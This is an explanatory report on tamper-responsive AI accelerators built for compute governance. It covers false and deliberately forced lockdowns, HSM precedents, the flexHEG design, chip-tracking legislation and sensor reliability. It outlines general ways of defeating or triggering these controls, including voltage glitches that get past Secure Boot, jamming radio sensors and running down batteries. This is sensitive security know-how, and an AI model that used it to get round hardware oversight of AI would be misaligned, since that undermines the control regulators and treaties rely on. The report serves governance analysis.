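# False and deliberately triggered lockdown of tamper-responsive AI chips

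## How tamper-responsive chips detect an attack and lock

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large amounts of matrix arithmetic that modern AI models require. Few companies can design or make the leading accelerators, and frontier developers need very large numbers of them, so researchers and legislators have proposed governing AI through the chips. A governed accelerator is an AI chip with a mechanism that can restrict or stop its use under an agreed rule, such as an export licence, a domestic regulation or a treaty. The chip's owner may well want to remove or disable that mechanism, so some proposals add sensors that detect interference and a response that stops the chip.

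A chip in lockdown will not do normal work. The lockdown may end on its own, last until an authorised person resets the chip, or be permanent. A false lockdown occurs without an attack or rule violation, for example when a fan fails or a battery runs down and the chip stops as if someone had opened it. In a forced lockdown, someone deliberately triggers the mechanism to deny the owner use of the chip.

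As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported an AI accelerator in service with a mechanism that locks it in response to tampering. Most of the practical experience comes from hardware security modules (HSMs), which are hardened devices that store and use cryptographic keys and react to tampering. HSMs are smaller, cooler and simpler than accelerators. Their owners want them to resist thieves, while a governed accelerator may have to resist tampering by its own owner. But both kinds of device get from a sensor reading to a lock in much the same way.

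### From a reading to a response

A tamper-responsive device detects interference and acts at once, even with nobody present, whereas a tamper-evident device only shows traces for an inspector to find later.

A tamper-responsive chip detects and responds to an attack in three steps. First, a sensor or a check produces a reading, such as the temperature of a board, the voltage on a supply rail, the electrical continuity of a mesh in the casing, the result of a firmware signature check, or the date on an internal clock. Logic then compares the reading with a limit the manufacturer set in advance. If the reading is outside the limit, the device responds, and the response can range from writing a line in a log to destroying the device.

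The Luna USB HSM 7, a small module made by the French company Thales, has temperature limits of 0 °C and 70 °C, each with a tolerance of 2 °C either way, according to Thales' *Security in Operation*. The limits on its 5-volt supply are about 3.9 and 5.7 volts, or 22% below and 14% above the nominal value. Because of the temperature tolerance, one unit may halt at 69 °C while another of the same model keeps running.

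The chip responds in the same way to any reading over a limit, whatever the cause. A temperature sensor gives the same reading whether someone is heating the module to disturb its circuits or the air conditioning has failed. Designers treat heat, cold and abnormal voltage as signs of attack because a processor outside its normal range can miscalculate, and an attacker can exploit the error. But most of the events that can push a reading over a limit also happen by accident.

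FIPS 140, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules and the main standard in this field, takes the same approach. It has four levels of rising strictness. IBM's installation manual for its 4769 cryptographic coprocessor (2021) describes Level 4 of the 2001 edition, FIPS 140-2, as covering both physical intrusion and compromise through conditions such as voltage and temperature. A manufacturer could meet the environmental requirement at that level through either environmental failure protection or environmental failure testing. Failure protection uses circuits that monitor temperature and voltage and, when either leaves the normal range, shut the module down or immediately erase its secret keys. In failure testing, a laboratory takes the module beyond its normal range and confirms that its security holds. The current edition, FIPS 140-3, allows either method at Level 3 but requires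 failure protection at Level 4. Shutdown is enough to comply in every case, so a manufacturer whose module erases keys when it overheats has chosen the harsher of two permitted responses.

### Five degrees of response

Lockdowns in commercial HSMs span the full range of severity and differ mainly in who or what can end them.

| Response | What ends it | What the owner loses | Device that shows it |
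|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The reading returns to normal | Nothing | Luna Network HSM, for mild temperature or voltage excursions |
| Shutdown while conditions are abnormal | Conditions return to range, with a reset if the device calls for one | Working time | Luna USB HSM 7 |
| Lock until cleared | A security officer clears the event and resets the device | Working time and staff time | Luna Network HSM with its default settings |
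| Erasure | Staff set the device up again and restore from backup | Any keys without a backup | Luna Network HSM with decommissioning switched on |
| Permanent disablement | Nothing | The device | IBM 4769 |

The Luna Network HSM, a rack-mounted appliance, appears three times because its owner can configure its response to tampering. Thales' *Tamper Events* lists five kinds of event for it: chassis intrusion, card removal, out-of-range temperature, out-of-range voltage, and battery removal or depletion. All five halt the device and deactivate its partitions, the separate compartments that hold keys. Two settings determine what happens next.

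Policy 48, "Do Controlled Tamper Recovery", is on by default. It requires the security officer, who has overall control of the HSM, to clear the tamper event before a reset can return the HSM to service. Until then, the HSM accepts only commands to view its status or clear the event. Policy 40, "Decommission on Tamper", is off by default. If it is on, a tamper event deletes the partitions and roles, and staff must then rebuild the partitions and restore their contents from backup. If both policies are on, the event also deletes the security officer's role, so nobody needs to log in to clear it. If both are off, the HSM only sends a warning and leaves its data accessible, a combination that Thales advises against.

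With its default settings, a Luna that overheats badly or loses its lid stops until a person has looked at it, and its keys survive. But if the battery is removed or runs out, the Luna decommissions itself regardless of how policy 40 is set, so a worn-out battery can do the owner more harm than a forced lid.

An operator may also learn little about the cause when a device locks. A tamper event on this appliance resets the hardware, including the link between the HSM card and its host, so the card cannot report what happened until someone reboots it. Until then, the only sign is a failed-link alarm, which is the same for a chassis intrusion as for an overheated card. After the reboot, the ordinary status command shows only the latest event, and the full list is in a separate support file. An operator with thousands of locked devices would have to reboot them before finding out whether the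 cause was a cooling fault or an intruder.

The 4769 has no setting that corresponds to policy 48. It is a plug-in card that handles keys and certificates for a server, and each one leaves the factory with a certified device key in battery-backed memory. The card signs test messages with that key to confirm that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. If anything trips one of the sensors in the secure module, "by tampering or accident" in IBM's words, the card erases all of its protected memory, including the device key. Without the key, the card is permanently inoperable, and IBM offers no way to recover it.

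Zeroization is the deliberate erasure of secret keys when a device detects tampering. A Luna still works afterward and staff can set it up again, but a 4769 is permanently disabled, without any physical damage, because IBM designed it to need one of the erased keys to operate. IBM's advice on temperature and batteries, which is meant to help customers protect that key, also covers cards that haven't been installed yet.

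### Why the bargain changes for an accelerator

Such severity is reasonable for an HSM. Until someone notices that a key has been stolen, the thief may be able to use it to sign false certificates or read confidential traffic. A destroyed key can't be misused this way. If the owner keeps a backup, as the recovery procedure for the Luna assumes, a false alarm means some hours of work and at worst a replacement card. That is a small loss compared with a stolen key, so the sensors can be fairly sensitive.

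Someone who attacks a governed accelerator wants its computing power. The chip may also hold keys for signing reports or checking permissions, but erasing them does not by itself stop the chip from multiplying matrices. The tamper response has to disable computation, either physically or by making the chip depend on a key to operate, as IBM did. The ability to compute is also all the owner paid for, and it has no backup. A developer can restore an interrupted training run from a saved copy of the model, but only another accelerator can replace the lost capacity, so the owner loses as much from a false alarm as from a real one.

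A milder response would reduce the loss from a false alarm. If an inspector could examine a halted accelerator and release it, the owner would lose only days of work. But a halted chip is still intact, and a determined owner would have time to work on it undisturbed. This is the main argument for permanent disablement, and it is strongest in the cases that treaty designers worry about, where a state openly breaks an agreement and has both the hardware and a laboratory.

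### The flexHEG proposal

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), one of the most detailed public designs for a governed accelerator, deals with that case directly. It describes a system called flexHEG that would let AI developers make verifiable claims about how they use their chips without revealing how they build their models. A developer might, for example, prove how much computation a training run used, or commit in advance to a limit on future runs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

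One of the design's two main components, the guarantee processor, monitors the accelerator and enforces rules on it. Depending on the version, it could read the accelerator's memory, network traffic or power draw and check these against the rule on the device itself, so that no sensitive data needs to leave. It needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, and it should accept new rules only when enough previously named parties have approved them. In the version that Petrie and Aarne recommend for robust guarantees, which they call the interlock, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that it can access directly. The processor could then hold up the accelerator's work without harming the hardware. Such non-destructive control is an explicit goal of the design.

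The secure enclosure is a physical barrier, fitted with sensors, that protects these parts from interference. It could surround a single chip, a circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, or an entire rack. Petrie and Aarne discuss the choice in terms of security, maintenance and speed of deployment, but it also determines how much hardware a single alarm can disable. A faulty sensor would disable one chip if the enclosure surrounds only that chip, but a whole rack if the enclosure surrounds the rack and the response disables everything inside it.

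Whether the enclosure needs to respond to tampering depends on the promise it protects. Tamper evidence is enough to verify what a developer has already done, because an inspector who finds broken seals on many devices knows that something is wrong, and this deters a party that wants to cheat in secret. But seals would not stop a party willing to openly break a promise about future use. For that purpose, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the guarantee logic or extract secret keys.

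A tamper-responsive chip can disable itself in more than one way. The most direct is active sensing, in which battery-powered sensors trigger a self-destruct mechanism; the response can come within milliseconds. Another uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in a component. If the component is a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting the wall changes the measurements, and the circuit can no longer derive the key. This method needs no battery, but it disables the accelerator only if the key is the sole means of decrypting something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware or tuning data. Deriving the key may also take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks. And because many devices share the same firmware, a single leak of it by an employee of the manufacturer could make the protection worthless across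 all of them.

A milder option needs no new hardware. Modified firmware could require the accelerator to have an operating licence, a signed, limited permission from the manufacturer or a regulator that the chip must occasionally renew to keep working. The chip would lock if the renewal did not arrive, without relying on a sensor.

Two of Petrie and Aarne's 25 design requirements address the risk that these mechanisms misfire. Number 19 is that false positives be infrequent, both in tamper detection and in the checking of guarantees, to avoid disruptions. Number 20 is that the additions should not substantially reduce the accelerator's reliability, which they suggest achieving by permitting regular maintenance or by configuring systems to tolerate some hardware failures. Maintenance is hard to combine with a sealed enclosure, because a technician who opens it for a good reason trips the same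 sensors as an attacker, unless the design provides an authorised way in.

Neither requirement is quantified. The closest figure is Petrie and Aarne's rough guess at the acceptable overall burden, which is a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% where regulation demands it and 20% with high-level political support. By a crude calculation, a mechanism that falsely and permanently disabled one in a hundred accelerators over their working lives would lose about 1% of the hardware's value. That loss equals the lower end of the typical budget, before adding the cost of the enclosure, the guarantee processor or the interrupted work.

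To guard against a compromised guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting several from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs. They add in a footnote that this may raise the risk of a single compromised processor sabotaging the chip's use. The effect depends on how many processors must agree for work to continue. If all of them must, then a failure in any one, accidental or deliberate, stops the accelerator, and each added processor makes such a failure more likely.

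How far HSM experience carries over is uncertain, partly because of heat. At the time of their report, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They thought the technology could be transferred if engineers could adapt it to the shape and heat of an accelerator. That would take considerable work. A barrier that keeps tools away from a chip can also obstruct its cooling, so another of the 25 requirements is that the system should work with air and liquid cooling without adding much thermal resistance.

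### What exists in December 2026

A flexHEG prototype measures power consumption. The export-control tools that companies have deployed on accelerators only report a chip's location, and people decide how to respond.

The main example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, introduced in December 2025. Customers install a software agent that sends data about the condition of their GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells as an accelerator) to a portal. Nvidia presented it as an opt-in service for managing equipment and stated that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". A later Nvidia technical post also describes the agent as read-only. On 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the company announced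 that it would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use the service, so that US Commerce Department audits could verify which chips they hold and where. Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

Fleet Intelligence supplies the readings in the chain described above, but not the automatic response. A wrong location report might lead to a visit from an auditor, which could be costly, but according to Nvidia's description, the software cannot stop the chip.

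US legislation is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have some way of verifying that the chips have not ended up in prohibited countries. The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely after Nvidia CEO* reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the act by November 2026. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the version reconciled between the two chambers. Eastland's report described the changes to the act as minimal. Congress had not then released or passed the final package, so the act was likely but not certain to become law.

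An earlier version of the act addresses the much-disputed idea of a kill switch, a built-in means of turning a chip off. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June, would have added the act to the House defence bill. Under that version, nothing in the section may be construed to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing ties a chip's operation to its location. Manufacturers could still build such mechanisms, and another provision preserves the government's other enforcement powers under export-control law. The amendment also excludes chips located in the United States and does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

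Huizenga's text handles a failed check differently from the 4769. If a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the Commerce Department may require a report, taking into account a reasonable time for people to verify or repair the mechanism. A fault would therefore be investigated before anyone treats it as evidence of smuggling. The text leaves room for stronger measures later. The Secretary would have to study enhanced mechanisms within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. These studies would cover ways to prevent unauthorised use, their effect on chip performance and the new vulnerabilities they might introduce.

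Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic member of the House from Illinois and a former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. In November 2026 he announced that he would introduce a stricter proposal in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which is based on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The proposal would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster has not yet specified in legislation what should happen to a properly licensed chip that fails verification because of a fault.

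## Batteries and enclosure sensors

A sensor that works only while a machine is running cannot detect tampering by someone who unplugs the machine first. HSMs with tamper-responsive enclosures therefore carry a battery, which powers the sensing circuit whenever the host is off. The battery also preserves the secret keys. Designers keep the keys in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, because a device can erase such memory almost instantly. The IBM 4769 erases it within 100 nanoseconds, according to IBM's guide to the card as used in its mainframes, *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* (Smith, Arnold and Kisley, 2021).

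A flat battery therefore means that the keys are lost and nobody can be sure what happened to the enclosure while the sensors had no power. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), a study of a radio-based sensor, says the device must treat even a temporary loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have altered the monitoring system in the meantime. A chip that locks when its battery dies is working as designed, and a more accurate sensor would not prevent the lockdown.

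### From the factory to the replacement battery

IBM switches on the 4769's protection before the card leaves the factory, so the battery and sensors have to work throughout storage and shipping to the customer. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) notes that peak temperatures and vibration in transit often exceed anything the device will meet in use, which makes false alarms more likely. It reports that manufacturers typically send such devices by priority shipping, in thermally insulated boxes with gel packs. This is practical for a plug-in card, but a rack of accelerators sealed in a single tamper-sensing enclosure would need a very large insulated box or wider alarm limits during transport.

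IBM advises anyone travelling with a 4769 to protect it against hard knocks, crushing, bending and piercing, and to pack it as they would for shipping if it might get very hot or cold. Even then, IBM does not guarantee that the card or its data will arrive unharmed. The card has no X-ray sensor, so a security scanner should not trigger its tamper response.

A transport mode can avoid part of this problem. Thales' ProtectServer PCIe 2, another plug-in HSM, erases its keys, settings and user data when someone removes it from its slot, but Thales' *Tampering or Decommissioning the HSM* describes a transport mode that lets staff remove it without triggering the erasure. A similar mode would make a governed accelerator much easier to move. The regulator would then have to control who can switch it on, because an owner could also use it to take the chip to a laboratory for tampering.

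A card in a running server can use mains power, but a card in storage relies entirely on its battery and drains it. Immler and colleagues list being unable to store a device for long periods as one of the main drawbacks of battery-backed designs. The problem would be worst for spare accelerators, which owners keep for months or years so that they will work when another chip fails. Installation adds a smaller risk. Resting an older IBM coprocessor on a conductive surface before it was plugged in could permanently disable it, because a short circuit in the battery wiring lowered the voltage and tripped the sensor.

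The IBM 4767, the 4769's predecessor, issues a low-battery warning below 2.75 volts, and IBM considers its batteries dead below 2.4 volts. The owner has to replace them between these two voltages, following IBM's instructions for keeping the memory powered during the change. If battery power is interrupted, the 4767 erases its memory and never works again, whereas staff can restore a Luna Network HSM from backup after its battery runs out.

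### A fleet of batteries of the same age

An AI developer may install tens of thousands of accelerators within a few months, so their batteries would age together. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet has 100,000 governed accelerators, each with its own battery, and that the batteries last five years on average with a standard deviation of six months. If nobody replaced them, about two-thirds would run down within a single year, with failures peaking at roughly 220 a day. If staff replaced them all in time but mishandled one in a thousand, the fleet would lose 100 accelerators, assuming the chips responded to battery loss as the 4767 does.

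A battery that outlasted the chip's useful life would not need replacing. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Many five-year batteries would run down around then, or after the chips had moved to less demanding work, possibly under owners with less money for maintenance.

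Smith and colleagues describe the 4769's trigger as the loss of both external and battery power. If so, a card with a flat battery could keep working as long as its server stayed on. An operator who ignored the low-battery warnings might see no consequences until the building lost power, when every chip with a flat battery would lock at once.

### Conductive meshes

Most tamper-responsive enclosures have used a resistive mesh, a fine pattern of conductive tracks that a circuit inside the device checks for breaks. Immler and colleagues examined the envelope around IBM's 4765, an earlier card in the same family. It was a flexible polymer sheet set in hard resin, with tracks on four layers. The tracks on the most sensitive layer were no more than 0.3 millimetres apart. A drill that passes through the sheet will almost certainly cut a track.

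Such a mesh is fairly insensitive to slow changes, because the circuit mainly checks whether the track is intact. But vibration, bending or repeated heating can crack a track and set off the alarm. Staat and colleagues call these meshes potentially brittle and expect ageing and environmental changes to cause reliability problems if designers extend existing techniques to a whole server case. An HSM from HP Atalla, which Immler and colleagues also examined, uses two covers pressed tightly against the circuit board. Prying them apart releases the pressure and opens several electrical contacts. A warped board or a loose fastening could plausibly open them too.

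Similar covers are common in payment terminals and also need continuous power. Shop staff carry and drop terminals far more often than anyone moves a rack-mounted accelerator, so shock matters more for terminals, but the battery problem is much the same.

A capacitive mesh measures the electrical charge that neighbouring tracks can hold between them. It can respond to objects near the tracks as well as damage to them, which makes it harder to defeat but also more exposed to ordinary interference. Immler and colleagues therefore placed their mesh between two grounded shields. If part of a shield was missing or not grounded, the measurement degraded until it no longer worked, so a corroded ground connection could produce a false alarm.

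Humidity would probably affect it as well. Polyimide, the plastic film that separates the tracks, absorbs moisture, which raises the capacitance. The circuit reduces the effect by measuring the difference between neighbouring pairs of tracks, which cancels any change common to both. This method would not fully cancel an uneven change, such as damp along one edge or a small coolant leak.

### Replacing the battery with a PUF

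Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that designers should move away from batteries because they complicate storage and shipping and cannot supply enough power for a sensitive measurement. The measurement system that Immler and colleagues built the following year draws about 0.6 watts. Running continuously, it would use about 14 watt-hours a day, roughly the capacity of a smartphone battery.

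Their alternative is an enclosure that also serves as a physically unclonable function (PUF), so the device derives its key from the enclosure each time it starts. The first version, B-TREPID, was an envelope wrapped around a circuit board's casing. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) gives its size as 18.5 by 9 centimetres, with 16 copper electrodes on each of two layers. Its successor is a flat cover, 14 centimetres square, that manufacturers can make with ordinary flexible-circuit technology. The 2022 paper draws on measurements of 50 envelopes and 115 covers and finds that the two types respond equivalently to external influences, so results for the covers should largely apply to the envelopes.

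The 16 electrodes on one layer of the cover cross the 16 on the other at 256 sensor nodes, each with a capacitance of about 50 picofarads. This nominal value is nearly the same on every cover and can't serve as a secret, so the circuit uses the small variations left by manufacturing. It measures the difference in capacitance between paired nodes, which gives 128 values within about 0.13 picofarads either side of zero. It divides this range into bins and assigns each value a symbol based on its bin. Together, the 128 symbols provide the key.

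A symbol is wrong when noise or drift has pushed a value into another bin. Immler and colleagues set the width of each bin to 2 × 3.29 standard deviations of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a value in the middle of a bin should leave it about once in a thousand readings, and at room temperature they found an average error rate of at most 0.1% per value. With 128 values and independent errors, up to 12% of start-ups would include at least one wrong symbol. The device therefore needs error correction, which uses helper data that the device stores when the factory first derives the key. Immler and colleagues left their correction scheme for a later publication. How often an undamaged cover would fail to produce its key depends on that scheme, and the rate could be far below 12%.

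The test covered manufacturing differences thoroughly but barely covered ageing. Immler and colleagues measured every cover with the same circuit in a temperature-controlled room, at least 100 times in quick succession. Averaging ten readings cut the noise by about 70% and allowed bins only 0.0034 picofarads wide. A lasting shift of half that width, around 3 parts in 100,000 of a node's capacitance, would move a value from the middle of its bin to the edge. In an accelerator enclosure, the error correction would have to handle any such shifts for years, through thousands of cycles of heating and cooling.

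Once the device is running, the same circuit monitors for attacks by checking for broken and shorted tracks and comparing each of the 128 values with the reading at the last start-up and with the reading just before. It also raises an alarm if any node's capacitance is more than about 15% from the average of all nodes. Designers have to tune the limits on change since start-up and since the previous reading to the application. A server that runs for months without restarting would accumulate more drift since its last start-up than one that restarts every night, so it would need a looser start-up limit.

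Removing the battery gets rid of the flat-battery lockdown, the limit on storage and the alarms during transport. A knock in transit can still damage the mesh, and the device will then fail to derive its key when the customer first turns it on. An attack on a switched-off device also goes unnoticed until the next start.

The owner could in principle recover from a false alarm by restarting the device. The alarm erases the working copies of secrets in volatile memory, but an undamaged enclosure can still produce its key. Immler and colleagues assume a harsher response to an attack, such as blowing fuses to permanently destroy the device. With that response, the owner could not recover from a false alarm.

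The small size of these covers is another obstacle. Covering only the lid of the 45 by 76 centimetre server in Staat and colleagues' experiments would take about 17 of them, each with tracks that could crack and 128 values that could drift.

### Radio inside the case

Staat and colleagues developed their anti-tamper radio with such larger enclosures in mind. Antennas inside a metal case send and receive radio signals, and the case and everything in it shape the result. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a needle changes the signal. A monitor compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. At each frequency, if the signal's strength is H now and was H₀ in the reference, the deviation is

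d = 1 − 2HH₀ / (H² + H₀²)

The value d is 0 if the signal's strength has not changed and approaches 1 if it has changed greatly. A signal at half its former strength gives 0.2. The monitor averages d over all the frequencies and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

Staat and colleagues tested the method on a working Dell server for ten days. A robot repeatedly pushed a 1-millimetre needle 40 millimetres into the case through 117 predrilled holes, while the processors alternated between idle and full load about every three hours. Load changes alone produced a clear periodic pattern in the readings. Earlier measurements had also shown the signal jumping when the power supply or the main fans started, so a reference taken with the server off would not reliably match readings from the same server when running. To limit these effects, the researchers recorded 300 measurements under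 varying load before the test and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most.

They then set the threshold just high enough that no ordinary measurement counted as tampering. With a laboratory instrument, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes, depending on the time. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. A lower threshold could have let the cheap version detect the needle at more holes, but it would also have caused false alarms.

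The false-alarm rate of zero results from the choice of threshold, so it is weak evidence of how a server would behave in service. The test also lasted only ten days. A server that averaged one false alarm a year would have a 97% chance of raising none in that time, yet 10,000 such servers would raise about 27 a day. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, for tamper-responsive enclosures generally, a false-alarm rate that is negligible for one chip could still disrupt training on a cluster of thousands.

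Processor temperatures in the test varied by more than 20 °C, but Staat and colleagues did not test humidity, vibration, mechanical shock or ageing, which they say a real deployment would have to account for. They suggest handling slow drift by gradually updating the reference, but note that this could give attackers new ways to attack. Liquid cooling would add another source of variation, because water absorbs radio waves strongly at these frequencies. If the liquid ran through exposed plastic tubing, bubbles or a change in coolant level could alter the reading.

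*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) still lists limited reliability due to environmental noise among the method's main problems. The paper reports that adding a surface that can electronically change how radio waves travel inside the case improved both sensitivity and robustness. Both versions need a battery, since the radio has to keep checking for tampering while the server is off.

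### Cooling and repairs

An accelerator enclosure must let out far more heat than an HSM's. Petrie and Aarne give maximums of 1,200 watts for one Nvidia B200 chip and about 23 watts for IBM's 4767 card. They consider placing the barrier between the chip and its cooling pad, where it would have to be very thin and would heat and cool as the workload changed, or around both, where air or liquid would have to cross it. For air cooling, they suggest a metallised foam whose exact shape the radio would sense, though dust collecting in the foam might gradually change the reading. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat through a heat exchanger to a second loop outside, which technicians could service without opening the enclosure.

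Repairs inside the barrier are harder. Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure once it is closed, but this becomes impractical for larger enclosures. If each accelerator had a 2% chance per year of needing physical repair, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 77% chance of needing at least one repair each year. They suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can tolerate a few failures. This works better where the accelerators connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, than in the grid networks of Google's chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

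With radio sensing, a technician could open the case, replace a part and record a new reference, whereas a security mesh cannot be resealed. But someone trusted would have to confirm that the case was intact before the new reference took effect, and a large data centre might need this check every day.

### Setting off the sensors on purpose

Anyone who can disturb a sealed enclosure can make it respond, and some manufacturers build in a direct way to trigger the response. The 4769 has a feature for erasing a card that no longer accepts commands. It requires physical access but no password, and it permanently disables the card. According to Smith and colleagues, the disabled card can still run diagnostics that help engineers find the cause.

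Thales allows only an administrator with a PIN to erase a module by software, but someone who can reach the rear panel of the ProtectServer External 2 Plus can mark it for erasure by hand. Applications continue to work normally until a reboot, when the module loses its keys. This may happen well after the person has left. Staff can usually set the module up again.

Cutting a data centre's power would not by itself lock battery-backed chips while their batteries still worked. But a warehouse operator or customs authority that held a shipment for long enough could lock the chips by letting the batteries run down, without touching the enclosures. The owner would find it hard to tell whether this was deliberate or the result of neglect.

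Radio sensing might also let someone trigger a lockdown without opening the case. Staat and colleagues note that jamming the signal sets off the tamper response, and conclude that the attacker gains no advantage. That is true for a thief who wants the secrets inside, but not for a saboteur who wants the machine out of service. The researchers' prototype had no trouble with ordinary radio traffic in a busy office building, and the metal case gives some protection, but they did not test how strong a deliberate signal would have to be to trigger a lockdown.

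## Temperature and voltage limits

An attacker can heat or chill a chip, or disturb its power supply, without opening its enclosure. A mesh that only checks for broken tracks would not detect this, so tamper-responsive devices also measure temperature and voltage. Limits on both are harder to set for an accelerator than for an HSM, because an accelerator produces far more heat and its power draw can change greatly within a second.

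### Why cold, heat and brief voltage changes matter

An HSM holds its keys in volatile memory, whose contents fade gradually after it loses power, and more slowly in the cold. Someone who chilled an HSM before cutting its power might therefore have time to recover the keys. An HSM with a minimum temperature limit erases its keys when it gets too cold, while it still has the power to do so.

Running a small microcontroller above its rated temperature can make it miscalculate, and researchers have used such errors in a practical attack on an implementation of RSA, a widely used encryption method. It is less clear whether this would work on a large processor. Intel's *Software-based Thermal Glitching* examines whether ordinary programs could heat a processor in a way that causes targeted, repeatable errors. Intel notes that hot spots, cold spots, uneven heating and changes over time could all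 play a role. If so, one sensor with a single upper limit would not catch every such attack.

Many chips use Secure Boot, which runs firmware only after checking the manufacturer's cryptographic signature on it. Petrie and Aarne explain that a voltage glitch (a short disturbance of the power supply) during this check can make an unprotected chip accept unauthorised firmware. On a governed accelerator, that firmware could leave out the rules the chip is meant to enforce.

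The disturbance only has to coincide with the check, so it can be extremely short. A glitch detector has to respond to a single brief event, because if it waited several seconds to see whether the voltage recovered, the chip might already be running the wrong firmware.

Petrie and Aarne write that an enclosure's sensors could detect voltage glitches, lasers, radiation, temperature and the rate of temperature change, among other things. They suggest distributing the sensors and letting each trigger the tamper response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one of them. But one faulty or spoofed sensor could then lock the chip.

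They also mention repeating important steps several times and comparing the results, a defence that relies less on sensors. A chip that got inconsistent results could run the check again before treating the disagreement as an attack.

### HSM limits and accelerator heat

HSM manufacturers can specify fairly narrow operating conditions. The IBM 4758, an older card, needs a supply within 5% of 5 volts, according to IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* (2014), and its operating temperature range is 10 to 40 °C. These are the conditions customers should maintain, and the tamper sensors may have wider limits. The Luna USB HSM 7's tamper limits are well outside both ranges.

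IBM's manual gives the 4758's minimum storage temperature as both 1 °C and 5 °F, which is −15 °C. A warehouse at −5 °C would be too cold by the first figure and acceptable by the second. Because the device permanently disables itself in the cold, an owner who relied on the wrong figure could lose a whole stock of spares.

AI accelerators draw far more current than the 4758, which takes about 1.4 amperes from its 5-volt supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts. Processor cores run at around one volt, so 1,200 watts implies a current on the order of 1,000 amperes.

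The extra heat leaves much less time to respond to a fault. If no heat escaped, 1,200 watts would warm a kilogram of copper by about 3 °C per second, so an accelerator attached to that much copper could go from 40 to 70 °C in about ten seconds after its coolant stopped flowing. At 7.2 watts, the same rise would take nearly half an hour, which might be enough time for someone to replace a fan.

Accelerators already slow down when they get too hot. If the tamper limit is well above the temperature at which this happens, a cooling fault should usually slow the chip without locking it. A limit on how fast the temperature changes makes it harder to distinguish attacks from ordinary faults. A failed pump and a deliberate attack could both cause a rapid rise, and the chip would slow down only after the rise had begun.

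A single equipment failure may also affect several chips. Meta's building has no central liquid cooling, so each rack of 36 GPUs relies on two neighbouring racks that transfer its heat from liquid to air. A fault in those neighbouring racks could affect all 36 GPUs.

### Cooling failures in 2025 and 2026

Sometimes cooling fails across a much larger area. In May 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to shut down an overheating data centre in Northern Virginia, according to Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*. Engineers throttled services and sent customers' traffic to other facilities. By the following morning, AWS was still adding cooling capacity to recover the remaining hardware, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had had a long outage of its trading services.

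The Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение covered the incident in *Перегрів дата-центру AWS спричинив масштабний збій хмарних сервісів та хаос на крипторинках*, based on Reuters reporting. It adds that the rise in temperature led to a loss of power, and that to avoid damaging the servers, engineers had to lower the temperature gradually before restarting them. The article also mentions a long trading halt in November 2025 at CME Group, a US derivatives exchange, after cooling systems failed at CyrusOne data centres.

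Hot weather can strain cooling systems at many sites at once. During a British heatwave in summer 2026, with temperatures of 35 °C and above, the chillers failed at a data centre on the grounds of Queen Alexandra Hospital in Portsmouth. ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* reports that the hospital had to move some planned appointments and procedures. It also mentions the 2022 heatwave, when data centres serving two London hospitals failed and full recovery took six weeks. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling at Meta's site could briefly need more power in summer than was planned for it.

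The three news reports don't give the temperatures the processors reached or specify whether accelerators were involved, so we can't tell how many governed accelerators would have locked. But all the failures lasted long enough to heat whole rooms, and the AWS servers that survived could return to service once they had cooled. If those servers had responded to an alarm as IBM's 4769 does, any that crossed a tamper limit would have needed replacing.

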